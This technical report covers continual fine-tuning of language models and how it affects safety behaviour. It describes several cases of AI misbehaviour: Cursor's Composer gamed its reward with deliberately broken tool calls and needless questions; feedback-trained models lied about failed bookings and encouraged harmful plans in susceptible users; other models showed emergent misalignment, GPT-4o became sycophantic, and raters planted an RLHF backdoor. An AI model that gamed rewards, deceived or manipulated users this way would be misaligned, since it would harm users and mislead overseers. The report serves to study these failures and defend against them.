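Historical records cannot show how a model's decisions would have changed later data. If a model predicts that a tool will break and an engineer replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have broken. Estimates of savings therefore depend on assumptions about what staff would have done. A sequence built from old datasets may also leave out new cameras, stricter quality standards or changes in how inspectors label defects. Only a trial in the working factory can test these effects.

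Some forgetting may be acceptable when conditions have permanently changed. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a study of automated inspection, found that a fine-tuned model beat the original on recent production data but did worse on the original validation data. The study still recommends deploying the fine-tuned model, because future products will probably resemble the recent ones. This reasoning applies less well to a general language model, whose users may still need any of its old abilities.

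### Sequential updates or periodic retraining

A developer can avoid a long chain of updates by returning to an earlier checkpoint, often the original released model, and training it on all the data gathered since. Every version is then only one round of training away from that checkpoint. This training can still damage the checkpoint's abilities, but the damage doesn't build up from one version to the next.

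Wang and colleagues tested joint training, which closely resembles retraining. On the 14 subjects, it beat sequential SFT by 10.1 points on the 8-billion-weight model and 8.2 on the 14-billion-weight one. On mathematics and programming, however, sequential training with replay scored slightly higher than joint training, by 1.2 points on the smallest of the models compared and 1.3 on the largest. Retraining may therefore bring no benefit when there are only two stages and a good store of old examples.

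Retraining takes more compute than updating in sequence. Suppose each month brings the same amount of data. Twelve sequential updates process 12 months' worth in a year, while retraining every month on everything so far processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months' worth. Making monthly updates and retraining once at the end of the year processes 24 months' worth. Retraining from a released checkpoint repeats only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute for a few thousand examples. Red Hat rejects retraining as too expensive on the basis of building a model from scratch. For a model of a few kilobytes, *SoftModel* (2026) found that retraining on the full record every time took fewer resources than any method for limiting forgetting.

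Retraining also makes it easier to correct mistakes. If a batch of data turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove it and train again from a checkpoint that never used it. In a chain of updates, every later version inherits the error. The developer can also reuse the stored data when a better base model comes out.

A company that can keep its data should usually retrain from a fixed checkpoint. If it cannot wait for the next retrain, it should make sequential updates with replay in the meantime. If it has to delete the data, separate adapters are the safest choice as long as requests are easy to sort by task. EWC or orthogonal updates are better when one model must handle every task, but the company should test them on a sequence of updates at least as long as the one it plans to run.

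## Checking and protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning

A model learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can undo this, even when the new data are harmless. Scores on the new task will not show the loss. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and a test of refusals can miss this.

### How harmless data weaken refusals

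Most SFT datasets contain only requests and helpful answers, so they never show the model when to refuse, and each example makes the model slightly more likely to start answering. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites research that traces this weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect. If "I can't help with that" becomes a less likely opening, little else stops the model from answering.

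Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models on public collections of ordinary requests and answers, then sent each model 330 requests covering 11 uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5, the score for the most harmful replies.

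| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not always add to it. Joshi and colleagues recommend small batches to limit forgetting, but they combined them with a lower learning rate, whereas Qi and colleagues used a higher one. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so an average over all categories can understate the change in some.

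People can also deliberately use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, so a company that sells fine-tuning has to test the trained model even if the customer's data look harmless.

### Replaying safety examples

If a model stops refusing harmful requests because it forgets its safety training, the standard methods for reducing forgetting should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unforgotten Safety* by treating safety as the first task in a sequence. They trained the original Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples. Half paired harmful requests with refusals, and half paired harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. They then trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 school mathematics problems or 10,000 programming examples.

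The table shows the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Papers usually call it the attack success rate.

| Method | Harmful answers after maths | Maths score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
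| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The two most consistent methods, DER and A-GEM, use replay. For each, the researchers stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 for mathematics.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores each safety prompt together with the old model's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities. During training, it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

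loss = new-task loss + λ · average (new logits − old logits)²

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) does not train on the stored examples. It computes their gradient, s, and compares it with the new task's gradient, g. If g · s is negative, a step on the new task would raise the loss on the safety examples, so A-GEM removes the part of g that conflicts:

g′ = g − [ (g · s) / (s · s) ] s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 2), then g · s is −2 and g′ is (3, 0). The model still learns from the first number, but the second, which would have undone its safety training, is now zero.

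Alssum and colleagues say that both methods lower task performance by less than 2 points, but in their results the mathematics score fell by 2.8 points with DER and 2.2 with A-GEM. The test had only 500 problems, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the true drop could be close to zero or twice as large.

EWC, the penalty on changes to important weights, did badly, losing more than half of the programming score and leaving most of the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics in place. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal values on the new data close to those of the safety-trained model, did much better and used no stored examples. But LwF depends on clean data. When a fifth of the mathematics examples were replaced with harmful ones, the harmful-answer rate was 55.6% with LwF and 3.5% with DER.

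The 66.0% figure is a poor estimate for current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the researchers' safety training was far simpler than the repeated rounds of RL used for Meta's official chat version. The result also depends heavily on the type of data. After ordinary SFT on film reviews, where the model only had to label each sentence as positive or negative, the harmful-answer rate was 6.2%.

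### Refusal examples or the old model's outputs

Replay can train a model to reproduce a supplied refusal, or it can keep the model's logits close to their old values, as DER does. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the effects of these two signals by training models with neither, with each alone, and with both.

Their models learned programming, German summarisation and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task and a new LoRA adapter merged after each. The replay store held 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on a set of difficult requests that sound dangerous. The results are averages over three task orders:

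| Training | Mistral 7B, harmful answers | Mistral 7B, over-refusal | Llama 3 8B, harmful answers | Llama 3 8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Refusal examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Old logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers changed the results most. It nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful answers, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching the old logits mostly kept each model as it was, including its faults. Mistral answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning and almost half after fine-tuning with this method.

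This explains why DER looks so much better in *Unforgotten Safety*. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their model to refuse, so its old logits were worth preserving. A developer whose model already answers too many harmful requests needs refusal examples as well.

Over-refusal would be easy to overlook because it barely affected the new skills. Mistral's average programming score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay. Without replay, Llama's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, but this drop is misleading on its own because the model also answered far more harmful requests.

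Adding more harmless examples to the store can reduce over-refusal. When the share of harmful requests dropped from 70% to 50%, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, but its harmful-answer rate rose by 1 to 6 points. This test covered only two task orders.

The order of the tasks also mattered. Without replay, Llama's final harmful-answer rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible orders. Training on science questions first raised the rate to only 10.4%, but when they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A developer therefore cannot predict the final rate by testing each dataset separately and adding up the increases.

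Measurements inside the model could not replace testing its answers. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal values on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. On Mistral, matching the old logits left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Using refusal examples lowered the similarity to 0.72, yet produced far fewer harmful answers.

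Repairing the adapters after training was less reliable than replay. SafeLoRA, which removes parts of an update that don't fit the model's earlier safety training, lowered Llama's harmful-answer rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it did not help Mistral.

These models all have 7 or 8 billion weights, and other models judged their answers without human checks. A shorter test on Gemma 2, which has 9 billion weights, showed the same contrast between the two signals.

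### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6% of the time on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

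Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset. RL had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the reward favoured wrong answers.

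More realistic data had weaker effects. Naturally occurring human-written data caused broad misalignment only when training also made the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned to begin with. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, which is a different failure from the loss of refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found little change on a standard test of harmful requests even when the model had this problem. A developer who tests only whether the model refuses could therefore approve a misaligned one.

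### Rank-1 adapters and the persona explanation

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of a single direction, the column B, to a layer's output. That is far too little to teach a model a new character, but it could be enough to bring out one it has already learned.

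Wang and colleagues found evidence for this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many features, few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

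They argue that training on bad answers strengthens a "misaligned persona" learned in pretraining. The RL result supports this, since a reward carries too little information to describe a malicious character in detail. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four openly downloadable models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate down almost to its original level.

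Persona features are probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active, and that restoring them also improves the model's behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected features during training. Misalignment disappeared at first but returned with longer training, partly through other directions in the same layer.

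A higher rank does not necessarily make the problem worse. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment in coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. A larger adapter may have room to learn the narrow fault instead of relying on a general persona. The 14-billion-weight version did not show this pattern, so the 32B result isn't a reason to choose a high rank for safety.

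### How far corrective training reverses the effect

A small amount of good data can apparently undo emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o became misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Thirty steps of supervised fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code then reduced its misalignment score to 0%.

Rao and colleagues saw an equally fast recovery but found that much of it was due to the length of the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within about 40 examples and stayed well behaved when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave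 again. They also found that sudden changes of direction in the adapter, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

The study shows that a quick recovery can come from the format of the corrective data. It tested one small model on only eight questions, so it does not refute OpenAI's result with GPT-4o.

Other attempts to prevent or repair the problem may only hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods used in practice. All three lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but some of the bad behaviour came back in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A score of 0% on one set of questions therefore does not show that a model has recovered.

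### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 openly downloadable models on insecure code, and a control version of each on secure code. They compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power, violence and deception. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 other models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three more did so in one run, so the result of a single training run can be misleading.

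Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a much broader effect, lowering the scores of all 12 models tested. This is partly because the test asks about harm and safety, which the training data was wrong about.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and all the consistent cases were in models with more than 200 billion weights. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and 13 datasets, reports no clear relationship with size. The two studies use different models, data and tests, so a company should not assume that a small model is immune.

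Stopping training early often prevented misalignment. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints are not available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after 39% of the training on average, which was too soon for early stopping to work.

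Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different learning schedules on one dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar training loss. The results may be compatible, because a model's loss can keep falling after its task score has stopped improving. Stopping early would then leave the loss somewhat higher but sacrifice little useful skill.

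Early stopping is also harder to use in practice, because Schreiber and Goldstein knew what the fault was and could measure how well the model had learned it, while a company with a few bad answers hidden in its data doesn't know what to measure. The company also needs a well-behaved control to tell when the problem begins. None of the models in these replications is among the strongest available in late 2026.

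### Checking an update

Before training, the developer should test the current model on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on open-ended questions about its opinions and plans. Every later test should use the same system prompt and settings, because the rates Qi and colleagues measured before fine-tuning varied with the system prompt. The results determine what kind of replay the model needs. If it already refuses the right requests, its original logits are a good target, but a model that doesn't, like Mistral, needs refusal examples.

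The number of test requests limits what the developer can conclude. If a model answers none of 240 harmful requests, the true rate at which it answers similar requests could still be about 1.2%. If it answers 10% of them, the sampling error is about 1.9 points, so a change from 10% to 12% could easily be due to chance.

**During training**, the data should include both refusals and helpful answers to requests that merely sound dangerous. Alssum and colleagues' 5% share of safety examples is a reasonable starting point, though in their tests with some harmful data, 50 safety examples with 5,000 others worked nearly as well as 250. More safety examples do not guarantee a better result. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, all well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

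After training, the developer should repeat all the tests and report each behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that a low overall rate can hide large changes in one behaviour, and that deception rises particularly often. Truthfulness needs its own test, because only five of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found damage to alignment or truthfulness showed damage to both. People should also read a sample of the answers, since the two automatic judges in that study agreed only moderately. If the model is updated repeatedly, the developer should run the tests after every update, because the damage from one dataset depends on what came before it.

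**A control update** helps find the cause of any damage. The developer trains another copy of the old model with the same settings and number of examples, but with answers that experts have checked. These answers should be about as long as those in the real data, to avoid the problem that Rao and colleagues found. If the harmful-answer rate was 5% before training, 15% after the real update and 12% after the control, fine-tuning of this kind accounts for about 7 points of the increase, and the developer should use more replay or a lower learning rate. The other 3 points may come from faults in the data, though a second run with a different seed is needed to rule out chance.

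If the updated model fails the safety tests, it is safer to return to the old checkpoint, fix the data or the replay mix, and train again. Adding a short round of corrective training to the failed model takes less work, but it could leave misbehaviour that the tests don't cover.

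## Training on live user interactions

When a developer trains a model on live interactions, users' reactions determine which outputs become more likely. These reactions are plentiful and free to collect, but users sometimes approve of an answer that is wrong, flattering or harmful, and training then reinforces it.

### Cursor Tab

The company behind the code editor Cursor has described two such systems in its own posts. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a huge record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

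Tab also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions distract people. Jain illustrates the method with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

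Cursor could have left Tab alone and added a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022 with a small model that used 11 inputs. It trained Tab itself so that the decision could draw on everything the model had learned about code. The training uses a policy gradient:

gradient of average reward = average of [ R(s, a) · gradient of log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the model's probability of taking that action. A step along this gradient makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The formula holds only for actions sampled from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before collecting data for the next step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

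The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

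### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. A simulation can copy the computer closely, but it is much harder to imitate the person giving the instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, posted in March 2026, describe training on real users instead:

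1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the update.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own programming benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

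One cycle takes about five hours, which is fast enough to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. This can also limit forgetting. Individual users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
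| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and no outside group has checked the figures. The first two measures, like the reward, are based on user reactions, so they can miss the same faults. For example, an edit with a security hole may stay in the code because nobody has noticed the hole.

The evidence that Cursor trains on live users dates from March 2026, and later announcements don't show whether the five-hour loop still runs. In May, Cursor credited the improvements in its next model, Composer 2.5, to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. One of these methods resembles SDFT because a copy of the model with a hint in its prompt acts as the teacher. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) adds that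 the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. By June, SpaceX had bought the company, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch.

### Why broken tool calls and needless questions paid

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without completing the task. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

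Cursor has not published its reward values. The table below uses invented ones, with 1 for an edit that works and −1 for an edit that fails, and shows the average reward for each action:

| Action | Task with a 20% chance of success | Task with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the edit | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Broken tool call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Needless question, no charge | 0 | 0 |
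| Broken tool call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |
| Needless question, charge of 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

On the hard task, both ways of avoiding the edit are worth 0, which is better than the −0.6 for attempting it. A discarded example produces no gradient, so training never rewarded broken calls directly. But each failed edit made attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the other actions, including broken calls, became more likely.

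Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, this makes a broken call worse than an attempt at either task. The second problem was harder, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. In the table, attempting the task has a higher expected reward than asking once the chance of success passes 50%. Because of a quirk that Cursor doesn't explain, its actual reward never reversed the incentive to ask. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

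Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula, but one option is to subtract a penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.7, attempting the hard task scores higher than asking a needless question. A useful question would still be worth asking. If the answer raised the chance of success from 20% to 80%, asking and then editing would score −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, compared with −0.6 for editing straight away.

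Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. This is plausible when an agent skips its work, since the user can see that nothing has happened. It is less convincing when users cannot see the fault, or when the fault is the reason they like the answer.

### Models that learned to manipulate susceptible users

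*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied both situations with simulated users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, other language models rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

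Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to use drugs, steal or commit violence. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights developed similar problems.

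Not every user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tested a version in which only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the model was not told outright that these users were gullible.

Training favours this behaviour because it gets a higher average rating. Suppose users rate an answer 1 if they like it and −1 if they dislike it, and 2% of them like harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. One that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that encourages only the 2% and gives the rest sound advice averages 1. The last average is only 0.04 above the first, so a developer who watches only the average would see a small improvement.

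The researchers had limited success in preventing the harm:

- Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.
- Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, it replaced lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.
- Existing tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. With 2% susceptible users, the scores matched those of the original model. Safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

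The model's written reasoning was also a poor safeguard. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning.

The simulated users are the study's main weakness. For example, users who asked whether to try something harmful had a good experience if they did, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour. The researchers expect the problem to be worse if each user has a personal adapter, because training would then adapt to that person's weaknesses.

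### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A less extreme version of the problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

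This was an ordinary central update, but user feedback helped shape it. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

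An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest, their rewards are:

honest answer = 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.7 + 0.2w

The flattering answer becomes the better choice once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 would pass when tested separately, but together they would raise w to 0.4, above that threshold.

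OpenAI's review missed the problem for several reasons. The model generally did well in offline tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new model, but the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so a model that had learned to attract approval would naturally do well.

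Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice users come to regret, but it wouldn't address faults they never discover.

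### Small models that learned overnight

OpenAI's and Cursor's systems learn from large numbers of users, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies a small model that learns on a phone or laptop from one simulated user. The model attempted 30 tasks each day, and each night a judge selected the attempts worth learning from. The system then trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on those attempts while replaying recent lessons. The study covers 127 runs that lasted up to a year.

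Most runs used Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model started with a score of about 13 out of 100 on purchases that never appeared in its training. After 14 days, the average score depended heavily on the judge:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
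| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The model improved quickly when it judged its own work, reaching 55 after a week, but then lost most of the gain. In a separate year-long test, models that judged themselves with access to the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards. Four adapter designs failed to stop the decline.

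**Misreading polite users caused sudden collapses.** Kongsilp next used a separate, frozen model to read the user's reactions. One version mistook thanks for success. It gave the top score to an attempt that ended with the shopper thanking the assistant for trying and leaving without buying anything. Three of the five runs trained on mistakes like this on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points and never recovered. A revised version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%.

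With the revised version, four of five runs were at 53 to 60 on day 14, but all four had dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were failures. The models got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was the judge. Having so few lessons might explain the decline, although some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with seven lessons or fewer in total. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

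The first night gives the clearest evidence that bad lessons do damage, because every run starts from about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs in which a separate model read the reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

**Customers could not see the result.** In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job, the agent changes records in a database that the customer never sees. Customers often gave sincere thanks for work that the agent had done wrongly, so 80% of the lessons chosen from their reactions were failures. The table shows the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-weight model completed before and after 30 days:

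| Judge | Airline (practised) | Retail (practised) | Telecom (not practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

Even training on correct lessons lowered the overall score from 23% to 13%. Almost three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and it got worse at telecom tasks. Each score is an average of only three runs with 20 to 40 test tasks, so changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

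These results may not apply to larger models or subtler skills. In WebShop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase. It bought something on 19% of the test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks with the true outcome as judge, but the products matched the requests no better. The judges also differed in that all except the true-outcome judge gave the model a second try after a failure. Still, the study suggests that a model should learn from a user's reaction only if the user could check the result. A programmer who runs the agent's code can often check it, while a customer who asks for a refund may not know the result for weeks.

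### Poisoned feedback

Users can also deliberately give misleading feedback to make a model behave badly or favour a false claim. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason feedback can be unreliable, but did not test an attack.

An attacker has more influence when fewer other people rate similar answers. If 10,000 users rate answers to a common question, 100 fake ratings barely change the average. But if only 50 users rate a false answer on an obscure subject, and all of them give it −1, then 100 fake ratings of 1 raise its average reward to 0.33, and training would reinforce it. A developer can limit how much one account contributes, but an attacker could get around this by using many accounts, so obscure subjects with a sudden rise in ratings need checking by hand.

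Attackers can also try to make a model misbehave only under certain conditions. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that people who supply ratings for RLHF can plant a secret word that makes the finished model answer harmful requests. They found such attacks harder to carry out than ordinary data poisoning. Their attackers acted as paid raters, so the experiment does not show how easily ordinary users of a chat product could do the same.

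Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. A company spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Many of the worst posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning, although Tay is often given as the first example of poisoned learning.

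Not all of Tay's offensive posts repeated users' words. It denied the Holocaust when a user asked about it, and eWeek describes the account as first parroting users and later producing offensive posts of its own. Microsoft never explained how this happened. Its research executive Peter Lee admitted a "critical oversight" without saying what it was, Fortune (2016) reported. It is therefore not publicly known whether users' messages changed Tay's weights, were stored and reused, or simply prompted bad replies. This makes Tay weak evidence about poisoned training, though it is good evidence that people will organise to attack a chatbot that reuses their words.

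### Private data in the weights

Live interactions contain source code, passwords, medical questions and other people's names, and a model trained on them may later reveal them to someone else. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some had appeared in only one document.

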